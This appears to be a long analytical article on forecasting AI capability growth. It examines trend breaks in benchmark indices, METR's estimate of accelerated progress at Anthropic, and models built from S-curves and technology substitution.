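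A break in the trend also does not show what caused it. According to Epoch AI's April 2026 report, over the same few months developers used more computing power per answer, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. Because these changes coincided, a regression on dates and scores cannot separate their effects. The report also found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Developers had not trained models for such conditions, which may explain the result, but the test also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to reveal most breaks.

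Epoch AI also found that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. If the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon rose in strict proportion, both would show the same speed-up at the same date. The sizes are compatible, since a factor of 1.4 lies within Epoch AI's interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up in the ECI, but the dates are six months apart.

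The trend in the 80% time horizon may have had more than one break. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the same series, describes stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On that reading, 2024 was a temporary burst rather than the start of a permanently faster regime. A model with a single break cannot represent a burst, so it averages the fast stretch with whatever came after.

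### Breaks and smooth curves

A steady acceleration can also look like a break. If the slope rises a little every month, two straight lines will fit better than one, because each can match the average slope of its own period. The search will then return a precise break date even though the trend did not change abruptly on that date. Epoch AI acknowledged that its first analysis did not test the break against smooth acceleration.

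The last row of the table gives a simple version of that comparison, using a quadratic whose slope rises steadily from 6 points a year in December 2021 to 16 in November 2025. The quadratic's BIC is 1.8 below the single line's and 1.6 above the searched break's, so the odds favor a sudden change over a gradual one by only a little over 2 to 1. If the searched date counts as two parameters, the quadratic has a lower BIC than the break.

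The one-off break and the quadratic give similar values for the past but diverge afterwards. After the break, the slope stays at 15.5 points a year, while the quadratic's slope keeps rising and would reach about 22 by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's 2026 report compared eight curve shapes and also found several accelerating ones that fit about equally well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did so on a particular date.

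### How soon a change can be detected

The analyses so far were all done in hindsight. Epoch AI's first search used scores from up to 20 months after the break it found. Forecasters want to detect a break much sooner, and Ho and colleagues used simulated data to measure how much sooner they could.

The study simulated a history in which models' true ability rose at a constant rate and then suddenly rose faster, while benchmarks became steadily harder. It generated noisy benchmark scores from this history and estimated the abilities again from the scores alone. It then fitted two joined lines to the best models' estimated abilities and counted an acceleration as detected when the second slope exceeded the first by a set ratio.

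With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two or three months. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference; the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

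The price of this speed is a high rate of false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories with no acceleration at all, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a real acceleration is under way in one period out of five, and the method never misses one. An alarm would then be right only 40% of the time:

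0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 0.40.

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof. In the one real case available, the 2024 acceleration had a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set.

Epoch AI's 17 scores show why a test that quickly detects a change in the rate of progress also tends to raise false alarms. An increase in the pace from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year puts the frontier only 1.8 points above the old trend after three months. Record-setting models since September 2024 have typically landed about 1.4 points above or below the fitted line, so at three months a near-doubling of the pace looks much like one good model. After a year the gap is about 7 points, which is hard to mistake for noise.

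A new model can be above the trend on one measure but not on another. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was slightly above the trend, though well within the margin of error, while its 80% time horizon was on the trend or just below it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

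That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, a speed-up that would be hard to notice, to 2.9, which would fit almost three years of earlier progress into one. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute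 did not account for the change, which makes that rival explanation look weaker.

The ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show whether the ratio is above or below 2, and this problem will often arise when a policy depends on a slope ratio.

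Much of the disagreement comes from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The forum post *over eight months of progress in two* reports how Mythos Preview affected Anthropic's own slope estimates at the time. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate is based on a two-month period that ends with a single very strong model.

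Mythos could also have been a one-time jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. If progress then continues at the old pace, a jump of 8 points puts a developer about six months ahead for good, whereas a faster rate adds to the lead every month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

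In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a middle position, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay infers that each is a version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart. If so, the unreleased models add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

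Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check without Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.51 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.93 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate. But if the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the rate is 16.4 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier rate. The record is so short that one release can account for more than half of the apparent acceleration.

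Even if the break at Anthropic is real, it may not reflect a new driver of progress. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the industry's break in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, while Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025. The public scores support this, since Anthropic was already gaining about 11 points a year between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus. Each company has therefore sped up once, roughly twofold, and the frontier as a whole has not sped up fourfold. nostalgebraist suggests that both speed-ups may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

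METR instead attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though with substantial uncertainty. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was late to adopt an existing driver of progress, its slope should now hold steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other developers that use them as heavily should show a second break of their own.

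## Building a trend from S-curves

To turn a list of drivers into a forecast, the forecaster must choose a rule for combining them. One rule adds the drivers' contributions, so the total is a sum of S-curves, one per driver. Another multiplies them, so each driver scales up what the others have achieved. Under either rule, curves that level off can combine into a total that keeps growing exponentially, and the conditions the drivers must meet for this follow from simple algebra.

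### Adding the curves

Number the drivers in order with a whole number i. In the simplest chain, total capability at time t is

S(t) = Σ rⁱ · σ((t − iτ)/w),

where Σ means adding up the terms for every i. Curve i reaches its midpoint at time iτ and has a ceiling of rⁱ. Each curve therefore comes τ years after the one before and has a ceiling r times as high. (In the regressions above, τ was a breakpoint; here it is the gap between curves.) All the curves have the same width w.

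*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies a looser version of this sum to AI, in which each curve has its own ceiling, midpoint and width. This helps it fit an uneven history. But the sum has a fixed number of curves, so it eventually levels off, and it has no rule for when the next curve comes or how high it goes. The regular chain has such a rule, though it fits the past less closely.

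Suppose that the chain has no first curve and no last one. Moving τ years ahead gives

S(t + τ) = Σ rⁱ · σ((t − (i − 1)τ)/w) = r · Σ rⁱ⁻¹ · σ((t − (i − 1)τ)/w) = r · S(t).

The first step only rearranges the time inside the brackets, and the second takes one factor of r outside the sum. What remains inside is the original chain with every curve renumbered by one, and renumbering an endless chain changes nothing. The total therefore multiplies by r every τ years, and it doubles every

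τ · ln 2 / ln r years.

The derivation compares only moments τ years apart. In between, growth can speed up and slow down, as long as the pattern repeats with each new curve. Gluzman and Sornette's *Log-periodic route to fractal functions* gives the general solution for physical systems that look the same at a series of scales. In the notation used here, the envelope of an endless regular chain is therefore an exponential multiplied by a repeating ripple.

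The sum also has to be finite, which is not automatic with infinitely many curves. Old curves cause no trouble if r is above 1, because each contributes at most its ceiling and the ceilings shrink going back. A curve far in the future is still in its exponential phase, where its term is roughly

exp(t/w) · (r · exp(−τ/w))ⁱ.

These terms shrink as i increases only if r · exp(−τ/w) is less than 1, which means ln r must be less than τ/w. Dividing by τ shows that the envelope's growth rate, ln r/τ, must be lower than 1/w, the rate at which a single curve grows when it is young. If young drivers grew more slowly than the overall trend, the most distant future drivers would contribute the most to today's total, and the sum would be infinite.

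With r = 4 and τ = 2 years, the total doubles every 2 × 0.693/1.386 = 1 year, and the sum is finite for any width below 1.44 years. If the width is half a year, each curve takes 2.2 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The total then grows by 91% in the year after each midpoint and by 109% in the following year, and it stays within 3% of a smooth exponential. Halving the width makes the steps visible. Yearly growth then alternates between 66% and 141%, and the total deviates from the exponential by up to about 18%.

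Gluzman and Sornette's method gives the size of the ripple for logistic curves. As a fraction of the trend, it is approximately

4 · sin(πw · ln r/τ) · exp(−2π²w/τ).

The last factor makes the ripple shrink very quickly as neighbouring curves overlap more. A 3% ripple would be impossible to find in AI data, because the measurements are far too uncertain. A straight line on a log plot could therefore come from either a single exponential or a regular chain of S-curves.

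Real chains are less regular. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) fitted a sum of logistic curves to the number of transistors per square millimetre on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. They identified six waves, with midpoints between 1966 and 2008 and gaps of 6 to 11 years. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. The ceilings rose from about 18 transistors per square millimetre to about 9 million, or roughly 14-fold per wave. With r = 14 and the average gap of 8.4 years, the formula gives a doubling time of 27 months. When Burg and Ausubel fitted plain exponentials, they found doubling times of 17 months up to the early 1970s and 33 months afterwards, so the regular chain roughly matches the average pace but misses the slowdown.

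### When the next curve fails to arrive

The same numbers can show what a stalled chain looks like. Let the last driver to arrive have a ceiling of 100. The drivers before it had ceilings of 25, 6.25 and so on, and all of these contributions remain in the total, which levels off at

100 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 100 × 4/3 = 133.

For any r, the final level is r/(r − 1) times the last ceiling. The table compares the stalled chain with an endless one, using r = 4, τ = 2 years and a width of half a year.

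| Years after the last curve's midpoint | Endless chain | Stalled chain |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| −1 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| 0 | 90.7 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 173 | 121 |
| 2 | 363 | 132 |
| 4 | 1,450 | 133 |

The stalled chain grows by 96% in the year up to the last midpoint, well within its normal range. Growth falls to 46% the next year and 8% the year after. Most of the stall happens before year 2, when the missing curve would have reached its midpoint, because a curve with a ceiling of 400 should already be adding almost 50 points at year 1. A forecaster who waits until that midpoint to check for the successor will notice the stall late.

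Suppose instead that the next driver arrives one year late and all later ones keep their two-year spacing. Capability eventually doubles every year again, but it runs a year behind the old trend and so stays permanently at half the level it would have reached. To return to the old trend, later drivers would have to be larger or come sooner. In a forecast that draws arrival dates at random, uncertainty about the level of capability therefore grows over time, even if the average growth rate is right.

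### Multiplying the drivers

When a trend is the product of several drivers, their growth rates add, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of METR's time horizon, which doubles every 131 days and so grows 6.9-fold a year. Its baseline attributes 46% of that growth to better algorithms, with a range of 31% to 71%, and the rest to more computing power. These percentages apply to the logarithm of the growth, so algorithms multiply the horizon by 2.43 a year and computing power multiplies it by 2.84. If algorithms stopped improving, the horizon would double every eight months instead of every four or so.

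Both of those drivers grow exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, consider what happens when every driver in the product levels off. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the function

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα).

The function f is a product of k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1. Time x is measured in units of the curves' width, and consecutive midpoints are α apart, with α at least 2. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for f in each of three phases.

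The first phase lasts until x = 0, one full gap before the first midpoint. Every curve is still tiny, so curve i is close to exp(x − iα), and multiplying all k of them gives

f(x) ≈ exp(kx) · exp(−αk(k + 1)/2).

The true value is never above this and never below a fifth of it. Since the second factor is a constant, f grows exponentially at rate k.

In the middle phase, some curves have levelled off near 1 and the others are still climbing. For x between jα and (j + 1)α, where j is a whole number from 0 to k − 1, the theorem puts f between

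(1/20) · exp(−(α/2)(k − j)(k − j + 1)) and exp(−(α/2)(k − j)(k − j − 1)).

Ge and colleagues condense this into the approximation

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).

From the last midpoint onwards, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as exponential progress whose base decays. Differentiating the logarithm gives the speed of that decay:

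ln f ≈ −(α/2)(k − x/α)², so d(ln f)/dx ≈ k − x/α.

The growth rate, which is the derivative of the logarithm, falls steadily from k at time zero to 0 at the last midpoint. On a log plot, the middle phase is therefore a curve that keeps flattening, not a straight line.

The slowdown does not depend on the approximation. By the logistic equation from Sandberg and colleagues, each curve here grows at a proportional rate of 1 minus its current level. For the product, these rates add up to

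(1 − σ(x − α)) + (1 − σ(x − 2α)) + … + (1 − σ(x − kα)).

Every term falls over time, so the total falls too, even if the gaps are uneven or the widths differ. Here are the exact figures for three drivers with midpoints at 4, 8 and 12.

| Time x | Growth rate | Multiplication over the next 4 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.98 | 81,000 |
| 4 | 2.48 | 2,900 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 56 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 2 |

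From the first midpoint to the last, the exact rate is about 0.5 above the approximation, and both fall at the same pace. Growth slows even though new drivers keep reaching their midpoints on schedule.

The theorem is hard to reconcile with AI progress because reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as models without reasoning on Epoch AI's index, and a pure product of logistic curves cannot produce such a speed-up. Ge and colleagues attribute the appearance of exponential growth to the multiplication of staggered technologies, but the theorem gives a constant growth rate only in the first phase, before any driver has begun to fade.

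The growth rate is almost 3 at time zero because all three curves are already growing at close to their maximum rate, including the one whose midpoint is 12 units away. Adding a fourth driver with its midpoint at 16 would raise the initial rate to almost 4. The theorem thus assumes that future drivers contribute from the start, so early growth depends on how many there will eventually be. Applied literally to AI, the theorem would imply that training for reasoning was already speeding up progress in 2019, five years before OpenAI released a reasoning model.

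However, a logistic curve starts near zero, and a factor near zero holds down the whole product until the curve rises. To fit METR's data, Ge and colleagues instead use base × (1 + γ × reasoning), where γ sets the size of the effect and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The factor in brackets then starts at 1 and has no effect until reasoning training is introduced.

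A chain can use the same device. Let driver i multiply capability by

1 + (r − 1) · σ((t − iτ)/w),

which rises from 1 to r. If one such driver arrives every τ years, capability doubles every τ · ln 2/ln r years, exactly as in the sum. With r = 4 and τ = 2, that is again once a year. The growth rate can now rise when a new driver gets going, which the theorem's version rules out, and if no successor comes, capability levels off as the last factor approaches 4.

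### Replacing or needing each other

The sum suits drivers that replace each other. Propellers and jet engines, for example, were two ways of making an aircraft fast, and a better propeller does not make a jet faster. Strictly, a replaced driver should drop out of the total, but the sum keeps it at its ceiling for ever. With r = 4 this inflates the final level by a third, but it does so for every driver in turn, so the long-run growth rate is unaffected. Tracking the old driver's decline in detail requires a model of market shares.

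Particle accelerators are another case of replacement, since physicists moved from one type of machine to the next as each approached its practical limit. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* treats the energy record as a single exponential and finds no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. So the changes of machine did not produce enormous leaps, although a ten-year threshold would miss quite large deviations from the trend.

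Multiplying the drivers' contributions makes sense when the drivers depend on each other. Ge and colleagues argue that reasoning cannot exist without a strong base model, and that reasoning makes a strong base model much more useful. In an additive model, reasoning training would contribute its full amount even to a base model that could barely write a sentence. However, drivers can depend on each other without their contributions multiplying exactly. Ge and colleagues list the multiplicative assumption among their paper's limitations and say it needs substantial work to validate.

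Total capability alone is a poor guide to whether the sum or the product is right, because regular chains of both kinds have the same doubling time. The two differ more clearly when an old driver improves and the new ones stay the same. If better pretraining doubles the strength of the base, the product doubles. In the sum with r = 4, all the older drivers together make up a quarter of the total once the newest has reached its ceiling, so doubling them all adds only 25%. Renewed progress in pretraining would therefore raise forecasts much more under the product than under the sum.

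AI's help with research fits neither construction well. It mainly speeds up other improvements, so in these models it would shorten the gap τ or the width w rather than add its own curve.

### The supply of drivers

The sum grows exponentially only because the ceilings grow exponentially from one driver to the next. If every driver had the same ceiling, the total would gain the same amount every τ years and so grow linearly. With ceilings of 100, 200, 300 and so on, it would grow roughly with the square of time. Assuming r = 4 and τ = 2 for the next decade therefore means assuming five more drivers, the last with a ceiling 1,024 times that of today's driver.

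The requirement that each driver add more than the last sounds less extravagant in other units. Drivers that each add the same number of ECI points multiply the time horizon by the same factor, so they are equal in size on the index but add more hours each time. The product hides this escalation in the same way, since each fourfold gain adds more hours than the last. But in any unit, exponential growth in the time horizon requires a regular supply of such drivers, which is an unexplained assumption of the model.

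A series of S-curves can also add up to a trend that levels off. *Forecasting* cites work by Theodore Modis, who showed that a large S-curve can be broken down into a cascade of smaller ones. Burg and Ausubel applied this idea to transistors, in what they call a speculative leap. They treated the midpoints of their six waves as points on one larger S-curve, which implied that transistor density would level off after one or possibly two more waves. The six waves alone are not enough to determine whether that curve or a continuing exponential better predicts the seventh, for the same reason that early data from a single S-curve reveal little about its ceiling.

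A large driver may even use up the material for its successor. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. The study counted a noun as an active idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. The number of active ideas followed a logistic curve after each breakthrough, and each new curve had a higher ceiling. But the number then fell below the ceiling, modestly after AlexNet (a 2012 image-recognition model) and severely after the Transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models). It had begun to bend down again after the arrival of large language models, although Lu and colleagues consider that period too short for a firm conclusion.

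They explain this by arguing that a bigger breakthrough draws researchers in more completely, leaving fewer alternative ideas to combine into the next one. More than half of the moves between subfields in their data ended in AI. If they are right, r and τ are not independent, and a driver large enough to keep the exponential going would also tend to delay the next one. However, the variety of nouns in abstracts is a very indirect proxy for the chance of a breakthrough. By the same study's measure, attention in computer science had been narrowing since 2017, yet reasoning models still arrived in 2024.

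## Modelling the handoff from one driver to the next

Sums and products of S-curves give total capability, but they give little information about how quickly one driver replaces another. Models of technological substitution describe the speed of replacement for ordinary products, and forecasters have tried them on markets as different as soap and energy. They are the obvious templates for modelling a handoff between AI drivers.

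### Two technologies

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric published a model of two technologies that meet the same need. If the new technology has a share f of the market, the old one has 1 − f, and

f/(1 − f) = exp(b(t − t₀)).

The new technology reaches half the market at time t₀, and b sets the speed of the substitution. The left-hand side is the odds of the share, so the log-odds rise linearly with time. The share itself follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a width of 1/b.

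Fisher and Pry measured speed by the takeover time T, which the new technology needs to go from 10% to 90% of the market. The odds are 1/9 at the start and 9 at the end, so they must grow 81-fold:

exp(bT) = 81, which gives T = ln 81/b = 4.39/b.

A takeover in 1.5 years therefore requires a b of 2.93 per year, which multiplies the odds by almost 19 each year. The new technology takes nine months to go from 10% to 50% and another nine to reach 90%. Before that, it takes almost ten months to go from 1% to 10%.

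*The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) reproduces Fisher and Pry's list of 17 substitutions, seven of which appear below.

| Substitution | Takeover time (years) | Year of 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Margarine for butter | 56 | 1957 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
| Plastic for metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |
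| Basic oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |
| Detergent for soap, United States | 8.75 | 1951 |
| Detergent for soap, Japan | 8.25 | 1962 |

The median of all 17 takeover times is 26 years, and even the shortest is more than five times the 1.5 years in the example. When Fisher and Pry rescaled time so that every takeover had the same length, the cases fell close to a single curve. The main outliers came from rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort went into promoting synthetic rubber. Shares also moved much more smoothly than total production, which wars and recessions can disturb without favouring either technology.

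This record looks better than it is, because almost every substitution on the list had already succeeded or was well under way. Plastic in cars was the only one whose halfway date was still in the future, and cars are still mostly metal by weight.

A new technology's share can follow a logistic curve even while the old technology keeps growing. *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates* (Oyarzun and Ruf, 2018) gives the example of two populations of cells that grow at different constant rates. If the new population grows at rate g₂ and the old one at g₁, the ratio of their sizes is proportional to exp((g₂ − g₁)t), which is Fisher and Pry's equation with b = g₂ − g₁. An old driver could grow 2.7-fold every year and still lose the market in 1.5 years to a new one growing 51-fold a year, so a falling share is not evidence that a driver is near its ceiling.

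### Several technologies at once

With three or more technologies, the shares cannot all follow logistic curves, because they would not add up to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, a companion report, found a way round this for wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power. New energy sources gain share logistically and declining ones lose it logistically. The oldest source that is still gaining gets whatever the others leave:

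share = 1 − (sum of all the other shares).

As newcomers expand, growth in this leftover share slows, and the share peaks and starts to fall. Marchetti and Nakicenovic move the source holding it into logistic decline when the plot of its log-odds is closest to a straight line, meaning that its curvature is smallest relative to its slope. From that date, the log-odds fall in a straight line, and the next-oldest source takes the leftover share.

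Suppose three AI drivers follow one another, each handoff takes 1.5 years, and the midpoints of the two handoffs are two years apart. Halfway between the midpoints, the oldest and newest drivers each have a 5% share, so the middle driver peaks at 90%. If the midpoints are only one year apart, the oldest and newest drivers each have 19% at the halfway point, and the middle driver peaks at 62%. Energy looked more like the second case, with sources peaking at 60 to 70%.

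Substitution in world energy was very slow. A new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, equivalent to a takeover time of 96 years. Substitution also seemed remarkably regular. Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted about 300 cases, reported a consistently good fit, and wrote that the system behaved as though it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". In their most impressive test, they projected market shares to 1970 using only data from 1900 to 1920. The projection for natural gas, which had only 2% of the market in 1920, was off by about 7 percentage points, and the projections for the other sources were closer.

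Their forecasts did much worse. They expected coal to disappear fairly quickly, and oil to have almost disappeared from West Germany by 2000. Oil was still Germany's largest source of energy that year, and coal still supplies about a quarter of the world's energy. Modis (2024) applied the same kind of model to the years since 1965 and found a significantly different pattern from that of the previous century. The 1920 test was weaker than it looked, because Marchetti and Nakicenovic already knew the later history when they worked out their rules.

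They were more cautious about new technologies. They warned that outside money often carries a new technology quickly to 2 or 3% of the market, and that its growth slows once it has to support itself financially. Nuclear power had reached only 1% in the early 1970s, too little to determine the slope of its growth curve, so they assumed a share of 6% in 2000 and tried 10% as an alternative.

It is also hard to estimate the speed of a takeover from small shares. In a 1.5-year takeover, a driver's share rises from 2% to 5% in just under four months. A forecaster who mistakes the 2% for 3% would calculate a takeover time of 2.7 years.

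### Successive generations

The models so far split a market of any size. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, also model the size of the market, which grows as each generation of a product attracts new customers. They start from Frank Bass's earlier model of a single product, in which the fraction of potential buyers who have adopted it by time t after its release is

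F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) · exp(−(p + q)t)).

The coefficient p covers people who adopt on their own initiative, and q covers those who imitate earlier buyers. Before release, F is zero. Shi and Chumnumpan, in *Modelling Market Dynamics of Multi-Brand and Multi-Generational Products*, give the equations for the number of units in use when there are two generations:

S₁(t) = m₁ · F₁(t) · (1 − F₂(t − τ₂))

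S₂(t) = F₂(t − τ₂) · (m₂ + m₁ · F₁(t)).

The first generation has m₁ potential users. The second adds m₂ more and is released at time τ₂. A fraction F₂ of the first generation's users switch to the second, which also gains new users of its own.

The table uses m₁ = 100, m₂ = 300 and a second release at year 2. Both generations have p = 0.05 and q = 2.5 per year.

| Year | First generation | Second generation | Total |
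|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 0 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 76.2 | 0 | 76.2 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 154 |
| 4 | 23.8 | 305 | 328 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 391 | 393 |

A year after its successor's release, the first generation has slightly more users than before, and a year later it has lost most of them. The total rises throughout. Adding the two equations shows why:

S₁ + S₂ = m₁ · F₁(t) + m₂ · F₂(t − τ₂).

Everyone who switches leaves one generation and joins the other, so the switching terms cancel when the two generations are added together. The total is a sum of S-curves, as in the additive model of AI drivers. Norton and Bass's equations therefore add nothing to a forecast of total capability if the forecaster already knows the two curves. They help estimate the curves when separate data exist for each generation.

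Norton and Bass tested the model on memory chips by estimating its parameters from part of the shipment data and projecting later shipments. This is a fairer test than fitting all the data, but the model can project shipments of a new generation only if someone supplies its release date.

A new generation also has little data of its own for estimating p and q. Schaer's *Nortonbass*, a software package for fitting the model, uses the same p and q for all generations by default, and Schaer warns that the fit may fail if they differ. Marchetti and Nakicenovic similarly recommended using the speed of earlier substitutions in the same system. Fisher and Pry's list gives mixed support for this. Detergent replaced soap at nearly the same speed in Japan as in the United States. In steelmaking, however, the open hearth took 42 years to replace the Bessemer process, and the basic oxygen furnace then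 replaced the open hearth in 10.5 years. A forecast based on the earlier speed would have been wrong by a factor of four. The speed at which developers adopted reasoning training could be just as poor a guide to how quickly they will adopt the next driver.

Several refinements would suit AI in principle. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* (2012) separates existing users who upgrade from people who skip the old generation, two groups that Norton and Bass count together. Shi and Chumnumpan give each brand its own release dates, which would allow for OpenAI and Anthropic speeding up at different times. But such refinements quickly add parameters. Shi and Chumnumpan mention an earlier model of Hong Kong's wireless market that needed 16 parameters for three product categories, only one of which had more than one generation. By comparison, Epoch AI had only 17 record-setting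 models with which to test for a single break.

The old technology's decline can also be much less smooth than these equations imply. Dattée (2017) notes that in many substitutions the incumbent's sales suddenly fall below the gradual decline that classical models predict. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so a decision by one or two of them could cause such a drop.

### Waves in chip density

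Performance data are a closer analogue to AI progress than market shares are. Burg and Ausubel compared three descriptions of their transistor data using AICc, a criterion similar to the BIC (lower is better).

| Model of chip density, 1959–2013 | AICc |
|---|---|
| Two exponential phases | −26 |
| Two logistic waves | −40 |
| Six logistic waves | −46 |

The two-wave model has midpoints in 1979 and 2008, and each wave takes 9.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. In the six-wave model, the climbs last 6.5 years on average, and the midpoints are 8.4 years apart. Each wave was therefore nearly complete before the next began its main climb. In the energy model, by contrast, peak shares of 60 to 70% imply midpoints only about 0.6 to 0.8 takeover times apart. The chip record looks more like a staircase, the pattern described by the step-and-wait model that Sood, James and colleagues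 (2012) proposed in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*.

The AICc scores support waves over exponentials, but they overstate the evidence for exactly six waves. Each wave has three parameters, so the model fits 18 parameters to at most 55 yearly values. Burg and Ausubel found the starting values with an algorithm that looked for steep rises followed by flat stretches and was set to favour the flat stretches, so it would tend to find plateaus. Their published tables also contain errors, such as a final ceiling of 9.95 on the log scale with a confidence interval of 6.9 to 7.0.

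The seventh wave is the more serious problem for a forecaster. Burg and Ausubel wrote in 2021 that it was due but gave no date. The sixth wave had its midpoint in 2008, so the average gap between midpoints would have put the next one in 2016, and the longest gap so far, 11 years, in 2019. Intel had stopped publishing the necessary figures in 2014, but Burg and Ausubel saw no significant change of trend in unofficial estimates, which suggests that the wave was already late by the standard of the previous five gaps.

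### An AI driver's share

Market share is easy to define for soap, but a forecaster has to choose a definition for AI. The simplest is the share of frontier releases that use a new method. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of frontier models had reasoning training at the end of 2024 and 50% had it nine months later. Fisher and Pry's equation would give a takeover time of 1.5 years, with the share reaching 90% by the middle of 2026.

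Such a curve would describe how a method spreads among developers. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, uses logistic waves in this way for companies adopting AI. The capability frontier, however, depends on the single best model. One developer with a new method can raise the frontier while the method's share of releases is still tiny, so the best score can jump suddenly even if the method spreads gradually among developers.

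The handoff could also be measured by each driver's share of training compute, with reinforcement learning's share rising as pretraining's falls. However, a driver's share of compute may differ greatly from its contribution to progress. A method that uses little compute can produce a large improvement, and pretraining's share can fall even while the amount of compute it uses keeps growing.

The share of capability gains comes closest to the definition of a driver. Epoch AI's slopes of 6 points a year without reasoning and 14 with it allow a rough calculation. If pretraining still contributes 6 points a year inside reasoning models, reasoning training accounts for the other 8, or

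8/14 = 57% of the gains.

Under this assumption, reasoning training's share of the gains jumps from zero to 57% when reasoning models appear and then stays there, since both slopes are constant. Fisher and Pry's equation describes an S-shaped takeover, so it doesn't apply here. The 57% also depends heavily on the assumption. If pretraining's contribution has fallen to 3 points a year, reasoning training accounts for 79% of the gains, and the scores would be the same.

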